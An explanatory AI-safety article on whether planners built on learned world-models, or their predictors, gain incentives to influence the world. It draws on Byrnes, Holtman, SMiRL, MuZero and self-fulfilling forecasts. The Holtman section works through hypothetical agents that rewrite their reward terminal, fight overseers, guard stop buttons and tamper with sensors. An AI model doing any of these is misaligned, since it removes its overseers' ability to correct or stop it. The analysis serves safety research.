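# Incentives to influence the world in planners that use learned world-models

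## The predictive model and the planner

A model-based planning system is a computer program that chooses actions by predicting their results. Its world-model is a learned model that predicts the next observation, or what would follow from some action. Its planner uses the world-model to forecast the results of possible actions, compares the forecasts and chooses an action. Researchers have built such systems for robot arms and video games, and some of them expect far more capable AI to have the same design.

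The planner chooses actions to change the world, and the world-model describes the world, which is why writers on AI safety often call it the predictor. Engineers train the predictor only for accuracy, but its forecasts alter events when somebody acts on them, and those events can return as training data. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether the planner and predictor together, or the predictor alone, could end up with an incentive to shape events. The answer depends a good deal on how the two are connected.

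### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to a mark on the table. *LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on world-models whose action inputs are ordinary sentences, uses a cup to explain planning. The planner predicts the outcomes of several action sequences, then picks the sequence that leaves the cup nearest the target. One full cycle has six steps.

1. The system observes. A camera supplies an image, and a network known as the encoder turns the image into a more compact set of numbers, the latent state.
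2. It predicts. The planner proposes a sequence of movements, and the world-model computes the latent state that would follow the first of them. The world-model then takes its own output as the starting point for the next movement, and so on to the end of the sequence. Engineers call this a rollout.
3. It evaluates. In many robot systems the score is the distance between the last predicted state and the encoded picture of the goal. In reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward defines success, a learned value function estimates how much reward lies ahead.
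4. It acts, usually by carrying out only the first movement of the best sequence before looking again and planning afresh.
5. It records what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
6. It retrains the world-model on the enlarged record.

No planner can try every possible sequence in step 2, so planners usually sample. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) describes the standard tool, the cross-entropy method. The planner draws candidate sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each by its predicted end state, refits the distribution to the best few and draws again. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues used this search to control real robot arms. After several rounds, their planner takes the mean of the final distribution as its plan, and the arm makes one movement before the search starts over. Acting and replanning in this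 way is called model predictive control.

*SAGE* (2026) distinguishes planners that search at the moment of action from the Dreamer family, in which an action-choosing network is trained beforehand on imagined rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third Dreamer, in which a world-model predicts outcomes, a "critic" network estimates their value and an "actor" network chooses actions. When the agent is live, the actor picks an action without lookahead, because outcomes were already compared during training. The actor still fills the planner's role, since it learned which actions to choose from the world-model's forecasts.

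Dreamer 3 also runs steps 5 and 6 continuously, so all three networks learn from stored experience while the agent keeps acting. This retraining creates a feedback loop, because the agent chooses an action based on a forecast, and the result becomes a training example for the same world-model that produced the forecast.

### Forecasts with and without an action input

A planner needs a particular kind of forecast, which one can write as

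p(next observation | history, action).

Read aloud, this is the probability of each possible next observation, given everything observed so far and given that the system takes a certain action. A forecast with no action input is just

p(next observation | history).

The two are related. To forecast without being told the action, a model has to guess the action as well and average over the guesses:

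p(next | history) = Σₐ p(a | history) × p(next | history, a).

Suppose the arm pushed the cup on 30% of the recorded occasions, a pushed cup fell 90% of the time, and an untouched cup fell 2% of the time. A model without an action input would put the chance of a fall at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%. That forecast is accurate for the recorded data but useless to a planner, which has to compare 90% with 2%. If the arm stops pushing cups, the true rate drops to 2% and the 28% forecast is wrong until somebody retrains the model, while the two action-conditioned figures remain correct.

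A forecast without an action input contains the term p(a | history), a prediction of what people and machines will do, including any that read the forecast and act on it. An action-conditioned forecast takes the planner's next action as an input instead of predicting it.

The notation is an idealisation, because many working models output a single predicted state and no probabilities. Also, a probability learned from records may not equal the effect of choosing the action. For example, if operators pushed the cup only when the table was already shaking, and the history does not show the shaking, the model will count falls caused by the shaking as effects of the push.

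### How the world-model learns

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. For the robot model of Assran and colleagues, the loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted encoding of the next video frame and the encoding of the actual frame, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

Gradient descent lowers this number. A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and the gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats with new examples. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he stresses that each step is backward-looking,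 because it changes the model so that it would have done better on the example just seen.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the loss through each operation in the network, using the chain rule of calculus. The alternative is to nudge the weights one at a time and rerun the program after each nudge. Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, calculates that with a million weights, nudging takes 1,000,001 runs, while backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

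### Planners built in 2025 and 2026

Meta's V-JEPA 2 project uses both sorts of forecast. Assran and colleagues first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the encoding of hidden parts of each clip. This stage used no actions, and the team note that the model's predictions do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a second predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Its inputs include actions, each represented by seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening between two frames. Given a picture of the goal, the planner could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were not in the training data.

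Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled up the same method, also at Meta. Their data cover 6,692 hours of robot operation with recorded actions, on 12 kinds of robot. Several cameras often ran at once, so the data contain 15,022 hours of video. The largest model has 8 billion weights. Over more than 50,000 test episodes, planning success rose with the computing power used in training, and a model's forecasting error strongly predicted how well a planner using it would do.

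Dreamer 4 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays the video game Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world-model on recorded play and found that only a small share of the video needs to come with the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In the rest, a learned placeholder replaces the missing actions. The action-choosing network then practised inside the world-model. The agent obtained diamonds, a task that takes over 20,000 actions in sequence, without having played the real game during training.

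| Model | Training data | Actions among the inputs? | How the system chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of internet video | No | It does not choose any |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Under 62 hours of robot-arm video | Yes | Search at each step |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded Minecraft play | Yes, where the recording has them | Network that practised on imagined play |
| RoboJEPA | 15,022 hours of robot video | Yes | Search at each step |

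In Dreamer 4, the predictor and planner share one large network, but two features separate them. First, the parts of the network that carry the current task receive the forecasts, but the forecasting parts do not receive the task, so the task affects a forecast only through the actions. Second, the shared network stays frozen during the reinforcement learning stage, so reward adjusts only the small add-on networks that choose actions and estimate value. Engineers could easily drop this second barrier. Hafner and colleagues mention in a footnote that training the whole network at this stage brings small additional benefits but requires more computation.

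In the reported experiments, the two robot planners and Dreamer 4 learned their world-models from fixed datasets and did not retrain them on the results of their own actions, so their forecasts did not affect their training data. Dreamer 3 does retrain on the results of its actions, though in games and simulations. The safety debate is mostly about systems that would do this in the real world.

### Three separate claims

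People who worry that a planning system will try to influence the world may mean any of three things, and evidence for one has little bearing on the others.

Almost by definition, the planner does some things for instrumental reasons, meaning that they help it reach another goal. A robot carrying a block to a shelf keeps its gripper closed on the way, although nobody rewards it for a closed gripper, because the rollouts in which it lets go end far from the goal. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes describes a system that values a better microscope, notices that a smaller laser would help, and comes to value the laser too. He regards the old argument over whether an AI would really be "goal-directed" as moot for such a system, since its designers built it to pursue goals.

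A different claim is that training pushes the predictor toward influence. Byrnes defined this kind of push in a reply to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger under *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. Training favours a behaviour that the model does not yet show if doing a little of it would improve the model's score, doing more would improve the score further, and so on. Byrnes calls such behaviour "incentivized". The term "training pressure" describes the same thing and is harder to confuse with a motive. In symbols, if q is the amount of the behaviour and L(q) is the average loss, there is training pressure when L(q) keeps falling as q rises from zero.

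A behaviour that would help a lot in its finished form, but gains nothing in its first crude version, is under no training pressure by this definition, because gradient descent moves by small steps and the first step brings no improvement. Byrnes cautions that a behaviour without training pressure can still arise by chance, or because the analyst overlooked some way in which it helps, so showing that the pressure is absent is only a good start on a safety argument.

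The last claim is that the predictor itself has a goal, meaning that some computations in the trained network happen because of the effects they will have on the outside world. Hubinger thinks such goals could arise even where training does not favour them, because a network that has them may be simpler than one that does not.

These claims can be true or false separately. A robot arm with a frozen world-model has a planner with many instrumental reasons to influence the world, but its predictor is under no training pressure to do so because training is over. A stock-price model whose owners secretly trade on its forecasts can drift toward self-fulfilling ones, even if it contains no goal and has no planner attached. We can check the claim about the planner by reading the design. Checking for training pressure requires tracing how the predictor's outputs get back into its data and its loss,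 and checking for a goal requires looking inside the network, which is much harder.

### From a safe oracle to one gear in an agent

Byrnes first hoped to do without a planner. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), he proposed a system that would learn to predict all the data on the internet while having no concept of itself. Users would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years, then try the treatment it described. He argued that a system that does not know it exists cannot scheme to preserve itself. One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knew how to build it, because a predictor that affects the world often predicts better if it knows about its own influence.

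Within weeks Byrnes had decided that self-unawareness was unnecessary. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, from August 2019, relies on restrictions instead. The system would only answer questions. Its builders would fix the training data and its order before training, and lock the model afterwards. Users would ask only about imaginary worlds without AGI. He argued that under these rules, because gradient descent is backward-looking, it would not push the model to seek out easier things to predict. He later added a note saying he had become less confident of this.

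The project ended because Byrnes came to think that prediction alone probably would not produce AGI and that reinforcement learning would have to be part of it. *My AGI Threat Model*, from March 2021, describes the design he had come to expect. A world-model, a value function and a planner all learn, and they keep learning after deployment. A separate reward calculator, which the programmers write, supplies the signal that trains the value function. Byrnes thinks learning after deployment is unavoidable, because an AGI that picks up a new idea in conversation has to be able to remember it and judge when it is useful.

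That design breaks nearly every restriction from 2019. The system acts, its actions help determine its future data, and nobody ever locks the model. The predictor remains as what Byrnes calls one "gear" in a larger agent, and it still learns only from prediction errors. In June 2021 he asked whether that gear, at least, could be trusted to keep modelling the world without trying to manipulate it. He ended up slightly optimistic but said he had no proof.

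He thought that proving the predictor harmless would be only "an infinitesimal step" toward showing that the whole AGI is harmless, and he expected the whole AGI to be "dangerously misaligned by default". He located the problem in what the value function ends up rating highly, which a harmless predictor does not correct. A more accurate predictor may even make a misaligned planner more dangerous. In the robot experiments of Zholus and colleagues, planners achieved their goals more often when they used models with smaller forecasting errors.

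## Pressure that arises in the planner

A planner can influence the world in ways nobody intended even if its predictor has no goal and is under no training pressure. With an accurate model, the planner may find harmful ways to earn reward. Designers may reward the planner for making its surroundings predictable, or for finding surprises. Some designers also train the world-model on reward, so training no longer favours accuracy alone. A planner that searches widely also tends to find actions whose value its model overestimates.

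### Harmful options in an accurate model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent whose owners can correct its reward function while it runs. They will probably get the function wrong at first, so they attach an input terminal through which they can send a better one. At each time step, the agent computes its reward with the function currently in the terminal. The starting function counts new paperclips.

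Suppose the planner can either make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, or use its actuators to enter a new reward function that always returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Entering the function produces no paperclips in the first step, but the new function determines the reward in the next step.

Planners usually multiply a reward one step ahead by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Over two steps, making paperclips is worth at most 10 + 10γ and entering the new function is worth γ × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the planner enters the new function. The world-model correctly forecast what each action would do. With a cruder model that had never learned what the terminal does, the planner would not have found this option.

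People would presumably try to stop the agent. Holtman remarks that it would start a fight with them even if its model predicted only a 1% chance of winning. Suppose that peaceful production brings 10 paperclips at every step forever, that γ is 0.99, and that losing the fight brings nothing. Peaceful production then has a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.99), or 1,000, while fighting has an expected total of about 0.01 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁹⁹⁸. If better defences cut the agent's chance of winning to one in a billion billion, the expected total from fighting would fall to about 10⁹⁹⁸², and the planner would still choose to fight.

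### Planning in an altered model

Holtman's remedy keeps the learned forecasts of the physical world but changes the imagined world in which the planner compares its actions. In that imagined world, the reward function currently in the terminal determines the reward at every later step, even if someone enters a different one.

| Action | Reward in step 1 | Reward in step 2, original planning world | Reward in step 2, altered planning world |
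|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Enter the new function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | At most 10 |

The planner now gets a higher total by making paperclips, and the real agent carries out the action with the highest total in the planning world. The agent's owners can still correct it, because at each step it builds a new planning world from whatever function the terminal holds then. Holtman calls the planner "indifferent" to the future signal because no change in the signal would alter the total it computes, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing an update.

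This indifference does not extend to the terminal as a physical object, because its metal can become paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap metal that is easier to get close by. He also applies his method to an emergency stop button, by having the planner plan for a world where pressing the button does nothing. This removes the direct reason to guard the button, but an indirect one can remain. If the planner considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips, it may predict that threats will work better once it has blocked their access to the button.

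The imaginary people in the altered world, whose terminal does not work, can also cause trouble. In simulations from Holtman's earlier research, they ended up attacking the agent, which had complicated effects on how the real agent behaved.

A real agent would count paperclips with a sensor, and it could get more reward by tampering with the sensor than by making paperclips. Holtman proposes capping the reward per step. In the example above, a cap of 20 would limit the discounted total to 2,000, so a 1% chance of successful tampering would be worth 20, against 1,000 for honest work. The cap has to be fairly tight, because at 5,000 per step the same 1% chance would be worth 5,000 and the planner would tamper.

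He would add alarms around the sensor and the computer, with a penalty of, say, 200 times the maximum total of the capped reward. Even a plan with a 99% chance of evading the alarms would then have a negative expected total, because the 1% chance of setting them off carries an expected penalty of twice that maximum.

Holtman does not claim that these measures make an agent safe. The learned model may be wrong in a way that leads to damage, a random exploratory action may break a safeguard, and the agent may build a second agent without safeguards. He considers reliably stopping such sub-agents an unsolved problem. His method also depends on the designers knowing which path from action to reward to cut.

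### Rewards for predictability and for surprise

Holtman's agent influences people because doing so helps it get an unrelated reward. Designers can also reward an agent for the state of its own predictor. *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) does this by giving agents more reward in familiar situations.

Each agent keeps a simple statistical model of the states it has seen so far in the current episode. Its reward for arriving in a state s is

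reward = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to s beforehand. A state with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69, and a state with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6. The program then refits the model with the new state included. The agent can therefore do well by moving to states the model already rates as likely, or by choosing experiences that change the model so that later states become likely. In the second case it is shaping its own predictor's data.

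The team chose settings that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, for example, pieces pile up. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's real objective. In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that began by sliding toward a cliff learned to brace against the ground and stop at the edge.

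Some agents accepted surprise early to avoid it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent had to go through doors that changed position in each episode to reach a safe room. Looking for the doors made its experience less predictable at first, but much more predictable once it was inside. The agent learned to look for them only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

Curiosity rewards have the opposite effect. Berseth and colleagues compared their agents with two established methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching states that are novel or hard to predict. In Tetris, the curious agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. The curious humanoids jumped off the cliff and rolled around on a treadmill, which produced many different falls.

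Entropy measures how varied an agent's experience is. The following figures show how much higher or lower entropy was than for an agent acting at random.

| Game | Curious agent (RND) | Surprise-minimising agent |
|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In the two Doom scenarios and Tetris, events are already so varied that a curious agent can add little variety, while a surprise-minimising agent has plenty to suppress. Gravitar and Berzerk, two older Atari games, are calmer when the agent does nothing, so a curious agent has to act to find variety. A surprise-minimising agent in a calm setting may do well enough without acting.

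These agents learned by trial and error and did not plan with a world-model. A planner with the same reward would have the same reason to make its surroundings orderly, and could look further ahead for ways to do it. The experiments did not involve people. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), a follow-up to *SMiRL* in a more everyday setting, added the surprise reward to an energy-control agent at a weight of 0.12. Simulated energy use became more consistent. In a real building, steadier energy use would partly mean steadier human behaviour, so a reward for predictability could become a reward for making people more predictable. The simulations do not show how far an agent would go to do this.

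### Action as a way of reducing prediction error

Berseth and colleagues drew on neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing. In these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the prediction error through perception or action. Suppose somebody predicts that a room's temperature will be m but feels a temperature of o, giving an error of (o − m)². Perception reduces the error by moving m toward o, while action moves o toward m, for instance by turning on the heating.

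In the robots that Meta's researchers built, prediction error changed only the weights of the world-model. In a predictive-processing agent, the error also drives movement, so the agent acts on the world without a separate reward. How it acts depends on what keeps the prediction fixed. If the prediction can change with the evidence, the agent can reduce its error by learning, or by going somewhere predictable and staying there. Critics of the theory call the second possibility the dark-room problem.

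If the prediction is fixed, it works as a goal. Take any utility function U(s), which gives a score to each state of the world, and define a probability distribution in which p(s) is proportional to exp(U(s)). Then

log p(s) = U(s) − constant,

and an agent that seeks the states it "expects" is seeking the states with the highest utility. Berseth and colleagues produced a simple case of this. They started the statistical model with a picture of a Tetris board that they wanted, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged blocks to resemble it. They had not changed the algorithm at all.

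A safety argument that rests on a system "only minimising prediction error" has to establish whether the error signal reaches the part of the system that acts, and whether any of the predictions are fixed. An agent that acted to match records of ordinary human behaviour would behave much like an ordinary person, which is fairly safe but not very useful to anyone who wants superhuman results. An agent with a fixed prediction of a world full of paperclips would also be minimising prediction error, but it would do so by acting to make that prediction true.

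### World-models trained on reward

In the systems described so far, the reward trains or guides the part that acts. Some systems also use it to train the world-model, usually because a model can predict a scene in great detail and still be a poor guide to action if it gets wrong the few details that affect reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about MuZero, the best-known system of this kind.

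Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero at DeepMind. Its model does not predict the next image. It takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a new hidden state from which the network predicts three quantities: the immediate reward, the value (how much reward lies ahead) and the policy (which moves the search will favour). The training loss, leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, is

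loss = reward error + value error + policy error,

added up over a short imagined sequence. The hidden states do not have to resemble anything in the real game. When the team behind *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) made MuZero predict observations too, its model became slightly more accurate but its behaviour did not change in any important way.

MuZero's model is trained to predict value, but the loss does not favour high values. If the value target is 5 and the model predicts 8, the squared error is 9, and predicting 5 would reduce it to zero. The targets come from observed rewards and the system's own search. In Atari games, the value target includes an estimate from that search, so an error can carry over into later targets, but observed rewards keep correcting the estimates.

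*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's loss and others like it, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and it proposes corrections. The flaw makes forecasts less reliable, but it does not reward optimistic ones.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, went further and trained the model and the policy to maximise one shared objective. The policy is the part that chooses actions. Simplified to a single step, the objective is the average, over outcomes drawn from the learned model, of

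log(reward) + log(p / q),

where p is an outcome's real probability and q is the probability that the model gives it. The first term favours a model that generates high rewards. The second is a correction that counts against outcomes the model makes too likely.

Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with rewards of 1 and 9. An accurate model gives each a probability of 50%, so the average reward is 5. The best model under the joint objective gives each outcome a probability proportional to its true probability times its reward, which works out to 10% and 90%. The average reward in that model is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9, or 8.2, so a planner that used this forecast without correction would overestimate the average reward by 3.2.

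The correction cancels out the optimism. For the poor outcome, p × reward / q is 0.5 × 1 / 0.1, which is 5. For the good one, it is 0.5 × 9 / 0.9, which is also 5. The objective therefore equals log 5, the logarithm of the true average. With an accurate model, it would be only log 3. Eysenbach and colleagues proved in general that no model can raise the objective above the logarithm of the true expected return.

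The best model is optimistic only where outcomes are uncertain, because reweighting the possible outcomes changes nothing if an action has only one. In a grid world where random noise pushed the agent equally in every direction, the trained model predicted that the noise would push it toward the goal more often than in other directions. The agent learned faster than one that used a correct model, as measured by its success in the real grid.

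This condition can be less clear-cut with neural networks, since a network too small to represent a predictable world exactly will model part of it as random. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the learned model predicted that the puck would slide toward the arm before the arm touched it.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice. Nobody knows p, so a second network estimates the correction, and the proof assumes that this estimate is perfect. For the robot tasks, the team removed the correction from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration and hurt performance, but kept the new training objective for the model. The guarantee doesn't cover the resulting system, which did about as well as a leading older method on one set of tasks and better on another.

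Even here the objective rewards the model for imagined success and realism, not for what its forecasts bring about in reality. Eysenbach and colleagues mention other methods that directly adjust the model so that it yields a good policy. Under such a method, a false forecast can score higher than a true one if it leads the policy to act better, and training then selects forecasts for their effect on behaviour. This can't happen in Dreamer 4 because its forecasting network is frozen.

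### Actions that look better than they are

A model can lead its planner to a bad choice even when training aims only at accuracy. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 movements. The model assigns the correct value to 999 of them, the best of which is worth 10. It assigns 12 to the last, unfamiliar movement, which would actually break the robot's arm and has a true value of -50. The model's average error over all the movements is only 62 / 1,000, or 0.062, so it would do very well on a test of average accuracy. But the planner chooses the movement that breaks the arm, because the model gives it the highest value.

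The planner can overestimate the value of its chosen plan even when the model's errors are common and equally likely in either direction. If ten plans are each worth 10, and the model independently overrates or underrates each by 5 with equal probability, there is a 99.9% chance that it overrates at least one. The planner will nearly always expect 15 and get 10. Searching more plans makes it more likely that the model makes a large error on one of them.

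Eysenbach and colleagues saw signs of this in a drawer-opening task. An older method, which trained its model only for accuracy, produced very large estimates of future reward, and they suspect that its policy was exploiting errors in the model. In a small experiment that gives clearer evidence, they forced a model to treat all the cells in each 3 × 3 block of a grid alike, so that it could not represent the exact position of obstacles. Without the correction for unrealistic forecasts, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal. With the correction, it avoided the places where the model was unreliable and reached the goal.

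Searching more does not always make a planner perform worse. In Go, MuZero performed as well with its learned model as an otherwise similar program did with the exact rules, even when it searched for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari games, extra search eventually stopped helping, perhaps because the model was less accurate, but it did not make performance collapse.

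He, Moerland and colleagues offer a likely reason in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games and found that the learned models were less accurate at evaluating behaviour that differed more from the behaviour that had produced their training data. But MuZero's search favours moves to which its policy network already gives a high probability, and the model tends to predict these moves well.

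More recently, Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, made one small change to what a model observed and tracked the resulting error through its rollout. In a small recurrent network, the error after one step was 2.26 times as large as in a comparison network with no memory. By the fifth step, the ratio had dropped to 0.021. A second design, closer to Dreamer's, had a ratio of 0.65 at the first step.

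Parmar then tested a real Dreamer 3 model and found that the disturbance changed the agent's action by 0.0080. The effect was tiny, but it confirms that errors inside a world-model can affect behaviour. The test used a debugging version of the model with artificial observations. Parmar also introduced the errors from outside, so the experiment does not show a planner seeking them out.

The standard remedy is to make the planner pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Engineers might train several models and subtract a penalty where their forecasts disagree. If the penalty is 4 for the movement that breaks the arm and 0.5 for the best familiar one, the scores become 8 and 9.5, and the planner picks the familiar movement. Parmar lists three versions. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. MOReL divides situations into known and unknown and penalises the agent for entering unknown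 ones. COMBO lowers the value estimates without measuring uncertainty.

Pessimism discourages the exploration that a model would learn from, and it fails if all the models make the same mistake because they were trained on the same data. Retraining on the results of each action also corrects errors, but only after they have caused harm, such as the robot's broken arm. A penalty for uncertainty would not have stopped Holtman's agent from entering its own reward function, because the model could predict the result accurately.

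## Acting on forecasts without telling the model

Undisclosed use is when people act on a predictor's forecasts and nothing in its data records that they did. Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* is the source of the earlier example of a stock-price model with secret traders, and it explains how the drift happens. The model learns to forecast a share price from a stock ticker and other relevant information, and it keeps learning as new prices come in. Observers trade on its forecasts.

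1. Suppose the model keeps forecasting a rise that does not come. The observers decide that the stock is undervalued and buy a lot of it.
2. Their purchases push the price up, so the forecast comes true.
3. Suppose instead that the model keeps forecasting a fall that does not come. The observers decide that the stock is overvalued, but they dislike short selling (betting on a fall), so they do nothing.
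4. The price moves as it would have moved anyway, and often it rises.

Suppose a stock rises half the time if the observers leave it alone and 90% of the time if they buy. Then 50 of every 100 forecasts of a fall will be wrong, compared with only 10 of every 100 forecasts of a rise. Each error leads to a correction, so training pushes the model away from forecasting falls five times as often as away from forecasting rises. Byrnes concludes that the model will gradually stop forecasting falls.

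By then its forecasts match the prices, but the model is wrong about the causes. The price went up because the observers read the forecast and bought the stock. The model's data don't include those purchases, so training can only link the rise to things in the data, such as the company's earnings or last week's prices. If the observers stopped buying, the forecasts would start to fail. Byrnes compares the model to a person whose mind a witch is secretly reading. If the witch kept acting on the person's hunches, the person would get a very distorted view of how the world works.

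Elsewhere in the post, Byrnes recommends training only on postdiction, which means guessing something already settled but hidden from the model, like the next word of an existing text. The guess then cannot change the correct answer. The stock model can still drift when trained this way. Each price is settled before the model guesses it, but the observers respond to the guesses and change later prices.

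### A toy market

Byrnes gives no numbers, and a small invented market shows when his conclusion holds. Each day a stock rises with probability r if the observers leave it alone, and with probability r + 0.4 if they buy. They buy whenever the forecast f, the model's probability of a rise, is at least 0.5. Retraining moves the forecast toward the observed frequency of rises, which is

F(f) = r, if f is below 0.5;
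F(f) = r + 0.4, if f is 0.5 or more.

A forecast f is self-consistent if F(f) = f, meaning that it is correct when the model issues it and the observers act on it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point of F.

If r = 0.5 and the first forecast is 0.3, nobody buys, the stock rises half the time, and retraining pulls the forecast up toward 0.5. Once it reaches 0.5, perhaps helped by a lucky week, the observers start to buy. The stock then rises 90% of the time, so the forecast climbs to 0.9 and stays there. No other forecast is self-consistent, and every starting point leads to 0.9.

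When r = 0.4, two forecasts are self-consistent, 0.4 and 0.8. A forecast that starts at 0.3 rises to 0.4 and stays below the threshold, while one that starts at 0.6 triggers purchases and rises to 0.8.

Noise can move the market from one state to the other. Suppose each retraining uses 25 new days and sets the forecast to the share of days on which the stock rose. In the low state, the stock has a 15% chance of rising on 13 or more of the 25 days, which is enough to start the buying. In the high state, the chance of 12 or fewer rises is only about 0.04%. The model would therefore spend more than 99% of its time in the high state, whichever state it started in. If each retraining used 400 days, the jump from low to high would happen about once in 30,000 rounds, so in practice the model would stay in the state where it started.

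With r = 0.05, the high state cannot last. A forecast of 0.6 leads the observers to buy, but the stock then rises only 45% of the time. Retraining lowers the forecast to 0.45, the observers stop buying, and the forecast then falls to 0.05.

| Chance of a rise without buying (r) | Self-consistent forecasts | Upward drift |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | r | Absent |
| From 0.1 to just under 0.5 | r and r + 0.4 | Possible, depending on the starting point and noise |
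| From 0.5 to 0.6 | r + 0.4 | Inevitable |

The drift is inevitable if the undisturbed rate is already high enough to make people act. If the rate is lower, the drift is possible only if their action has a large enough effect to keep the forecast above the threshold. Byrnes's claim that the model stops forecasting falls is therefore right for stocks that would rise at least half the time anyway, but too strong for the others. The drift also depends on hiding the purchases from the model, since a model whose data recorded them could learn r and r + 0.4 separately.

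The observers may not notice that anything is wrong. If r is 0.5 and a broken model outputs 0.6 every day, the stock will rise on 90% of those days, and the model's owners will probably think it excellent. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) describes an economist whose worthless theory predicts that a bank will collapse. The economist publishes the prediction, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. The collapse is no evidence for the theory, because it would have followed the announcement whether the theory was right or wrong.

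Kopec calls a forecast "weakly self-fulfilling" if spreading it makes the event more likely without guaranteeing it, as in the toy market. A correct forecast of this kind may still be some evidence for the theory behind it. In one of his examples, a three-voter election, the predicted result is three times as likely if the analyst's hypothesis is true as if it is false. If a public announcement of the forecast sways one voter, the result is only twice as likely under the hypothesis. In other versions, the announcement makes the evidence stronger or turns it against the hypothesis.

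### Responses that grow with the forecast

The observers in the toy market either buy or do nothing. On many real platforms, the response grows steadily with the forecast. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. In simplified form,

average watch time = s + β × forecast,

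where s is the part that depends on the video's quality and β is the strength of the feedback. If s is 10 minutes and β is 0.5, a first forecast of 10 leads to 15 minutes of watching. Retraining raises the forecast to 15, then 17.5, and eventually 20, which is s / (1 − β). The final forecast is accurate, but half of the predicted time comes from the site's own promotion.

The forecasts settle only if β is between −1 and 1. With β = 1.5 they grow without limit, from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and so on. Hardt shows that engineers can stop this by adding a term to the loss that penalizes large forecasts. In this example, a penalty of three times the squared forecast makes the forecast settle at 4 minutes. Visitors then watch for 10 + 1.5 × 4 = 16 minutes, so the forecast is stable but far too low. If β is the same for every video, the forecasts still rank videos correctly by quality, and Hardt proves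 that retraining recovers this ranking even when the feedback is very strong.

He also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. In the case with β = 0.5, the forecast goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5. The second change is half the size of the first, so β is 0.5 and s is 15 − 0.5 × 10, or 10. Engineers could calculate both without a record of how the site used its forecasts. But the method assumes that the response is linear and that quality and feedback stay constant. Applied to the toy market, where forecasts might go from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9, it would put the stock's undisturbed chance of rising at −0.1, which is impossible.

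*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulation of a recommendation platform with a similar loop. Recommending something raised the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and not recommending it lowered the probability by the same amount. The model began without bias. After about 10,000 steps of use and retraining, it overestimated one group's underlying interest and underestimated another's, each by about 0.2, and the errors stayed at that level. In practice, a user might click on something once and keep getting similar recommendations without being interested in them.

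### Police patrols

Unlike Byrnes's observers, who change the price itself, police officers who follow a forecast may change only the records. King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that extra patrols will record more crime in an area even if no more crime takes place there.

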